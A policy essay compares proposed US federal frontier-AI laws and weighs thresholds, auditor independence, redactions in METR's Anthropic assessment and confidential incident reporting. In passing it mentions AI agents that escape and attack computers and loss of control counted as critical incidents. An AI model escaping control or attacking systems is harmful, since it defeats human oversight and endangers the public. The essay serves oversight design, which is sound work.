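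The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Doubling that 23 times would multiply it by about 8 million, to more than 100,000 years of full-time work for one person. This calculation only illustrates how badly the two speeds match and should not be read as a forecast.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the November figure is equally robust, seven years would bring between 21 and 26 doublings. The task lengths are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

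The meaning of a doubling is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the trend from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

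A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so progress on real work is slower than the chart suggests. But a regulator that takes seven years would still be late, because even a doubling time of a full year would mean seven doublings by then, a 128-fold increase.

OSHA is slow largely because it must prove, industry by industry, that a risk is significant and a rule is feasible. A new AI regulator would be that slow only if Congress gave it a similar burden. Requiring companies to let outsiders test every new model is also likely to stay useful longer than requiring one particular test, which may become outdated as models improve.

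### The proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Anthropic had been privately circulating a fourth bill in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

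| Proposal | Who would test or check the labs | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a lab needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the labs | Order from the Commerce Secretary |
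| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Persuade a court that a catastrophe is imminent |

None of these proposals is law. The original FRONTIER bill went to committee in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November (Targeted News Service), and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline the same day. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

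The proposals differ on whether to override state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois statutes, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, though the company called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it. By December, none of the three bills in Congress overrode stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

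Penalties would also rise, from up to $1 million per violation under SB 53 to up to $1 million per violation per day under the July version of FRONTIER. A lab that broke its framework for 100 days would risk $100 million instead of $1 million. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That would give each lab a reason to control its own models but, unlike the nuclear operators' shared insurance, no reason to worry about its rivals' models.

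### Fixed thresholds or a power to update them

A number in a statute is clear, so companies can plan around it, and only legislators can change it, so a hostile administration cannot quietly weaken it. But the number may be obsolete within a year or two. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, argues that this is a much bigger problem in a federal law than in California's SB 53. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to its definitions annually, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to have the power to change which models the law covers and what labs must report.

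The July version of FRONTIER would grant part of that power. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules on the minimum contents of a safety framework. At the pace METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would triple in that time. The regulator could also raise, but not lower, the law's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Raising them would spare smaller developers from rules they do not need. But if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

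The opposite worry is that an early rule will lock in a poor method. Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie Endowment report advises California on carrying out SB 53, warn that the state's first decisions will shape its approach for years. These include which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Anthropic's experience with biology tests shows how a method can fail. If a legislature had ordered labs in 2023 to run the quick tests then available, labs would still have to run them, although the results are now of little use in judging the danger. A rule requiring each lab to justify its choice of tests to an outside expert would have stayed useful longer, but it would also have left more room for dispute.

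The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit the speed of AI progress. CAISI could order labs to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into building them, and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Using this power would give a slow regulator time to catch up.

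Capability growth is hard to measure, though. METR judged in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, an inspector with that much uncertainty could not tell whether Anthropic was well under it or far over it. Limits on computing power or staffing would be easier to check, but labs that found more efficient methods could still speed up.

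### Should a lab be able to weaken its framework?

ARI objects that under SB 53 a company can drop a safety commitment by publishing a new policy, and that the law does not require a lab to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already on sale. A ban on weakening published frameworks would address the first objection but would probably lead labs to promise less. Platforms cut their promises under the EU's disinformation code when audits were approaching, and a lab that could never withdraw a promise would be even more careful about making one.

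Anthropic's account of its own policy supports this concern. Before revising the policy, Anthropic considered defining the safeguards for its most dangerous future models in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A company bound by law to keep every promise would be more tempted to weaken its definitions this way. Anthropic also argues that the earlier policy pushed it to build better safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biological content.

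A waiting period would be milder than a ban on weakening frameworks. A lab that wanted to weaken its framework would have to publish the new text, say, 60 days before releasing a model under it, whereas SB 53 requires publication only within 30 days after the change. Regulators, employees and rival labs could object while the old safeguard still applied, and a lab could still correct a promise that had turned out to be useless. Labs would also be less reluctant to make promises than under a ban. The drawback is the delay, which a lab in a close race would dislike.

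Minimum requirements would reduce the damage a lab could do by rewriting its framework, and the July version of FRONTIER orders the regulator to write some. As with hospital accreditors, labs would then probably have less reason to go beyond the minimum.

### Who inspects, who chooses and who pays

Illinois requires labs to undergo outside audits. The July version of FRONTIER would require an annual audit of every lab that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has more than $50 million in revenue. Labs with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

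Under the bill, the lab would still choose its verifier. Licensing keeps out unqualified firms, but approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not stop banks from shopping among rating agencies. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on the verifiers' independence, which might expose shopping for lenient verifiers but would not prevent it. The White House's approach has the same weakness. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and a lab with a few weeks to find an auditor will probably turn to people it already knows.

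The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that a public body could instead collect a fee from every lab, choose each lab's evaluator and pay the evaluator a fixed price. It could also have another evaluator repeat some of the tests. The main objection is that few people can do this work. If only four organisations are competent to test a frontier model, and each has a different specialty, random assignment may send a lab the wrong one. But there are also few labs, so the public body could match them to evaluators by hand.

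Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside the companies before internal use or release. This would end the labs' control over who tests them, but it would make the evaluators depend on the administration, as the PCAOB depends on whoever runs the SEC. The Trump administration has already renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI, which CSIS treats as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety. A private inspector alongside the public one, as in nuclear power, would keep some watch on the labs under a lax administration.

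### Evaluators inside the labs

Some labs have admitted outside evaluators without waiting for a law. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" in every company, because otherwise a lab that objects to monitors can refuse them.

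METR needed inside access to assess AI research at Anthropic between August and October, because the published reports alone would not have been enough. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and read internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no money from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data.

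But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a real safety argument as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In its October announcement, while METR was still working on the assessment, Anthropic had said it could require only narrow redactions.

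### What the public learns

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to the accountants' old peer reviews than to the PCAOB's inspection reports, because the public sees the evaluator's conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. That conclusion is better than nothing if readers trust the evaluator, but they cannot check it.

A lab that edits its own reports can also leave out its doubts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the best estimate just under two and said that exceeding two was plausible. The public version was arguably accurate, but it didn't show how close the call was, and readers found out only because METR had read both.

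Under the July version of FRONTIER, a lab would publish a redacted copy of its annual audit and send the report to the regulator, the federal attorney general and any state attorney general who asked for it. If the officials received the full text, they could judge whether the redactions were reasonable, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors can when they read INPO's confidential findings. A law could also bar labs from redacting an evaluator's overall conclusion or its account of what was removed. Anthropic's agreement with METR already protected much of this material from redaction.

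### Sharing incidents in confidence

AI labs could gain even more than nuclear operators do from sharing reports of mishaps confidentially, because the labs' agents run similar software and may fail in similar ways. Confidentiality would also help protect labs in lawsuits that cite companies' own warnings as evidence against them. The argument against secrecy is that the public, whose computers escaped agents may attack, would learn of a pattern of mishaps only after serious harm.

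The July version of FRONTIER asks labs to report more than SB 53 does. Theft of model weights and loss of control would both count as critical incidents even if nobody died, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But the reports would go to the new regulator, and state attorneys general, who could sue the lab for up to $1 million a day, could opt in to receive them. Labs would therefore probably report only what they must, in careful language, and leave out the near misses that engineers elsewhere could learn from.

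A law could separate enforcement from learning. Labs would have to report serious incidents to the regulator, which could publish them and punish violations. They could report near misses to a technical body, which would remove the company's name and share the lesson with every lab. The technical body would tell the regulator about patterns but not individual reports, except where lives were in danger. This arrangement would fail if labs classed serious incidents as near misses, so the regulator would need to audit a sample.

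### Expiry dates and review dates

OSHA's outdated limits show why laws should include a schedule for their own review. A review every three years would be frequent for OSHA, but at the pace METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in that period, a thousandfold increase. An AI regulator probably needs to review its technical thresholds at least once a year.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review date, because the law lapses if they do nothing. That risk is reasonable for a restriction that might outlive its purpose. Emergency orders under the July version of FRONTIER would lapse after 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final, and the Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only with fresh findings. The Secretary would also have to justify the order if the lab asked for a hearing. An expiry date also suits limits on states'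 power to regulate AI. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released earlier in 2026, would have restricted state AI laws for three years, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

Basic duties such as reporting incidents should continue until Congress replaces them. If they expired automatically, an industry that disliked them could end them by keeping Congress from voting. The SAFE AI Act has a related problem, because most of its measures would not begin for 18 months. At the pace METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once. The courts took a comparable power away from the Department of Agriculture in the Supreme Beef case because Congress had not clearly granted it,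 so it matters that the statute spells out when the Secretary may use the emergency power.
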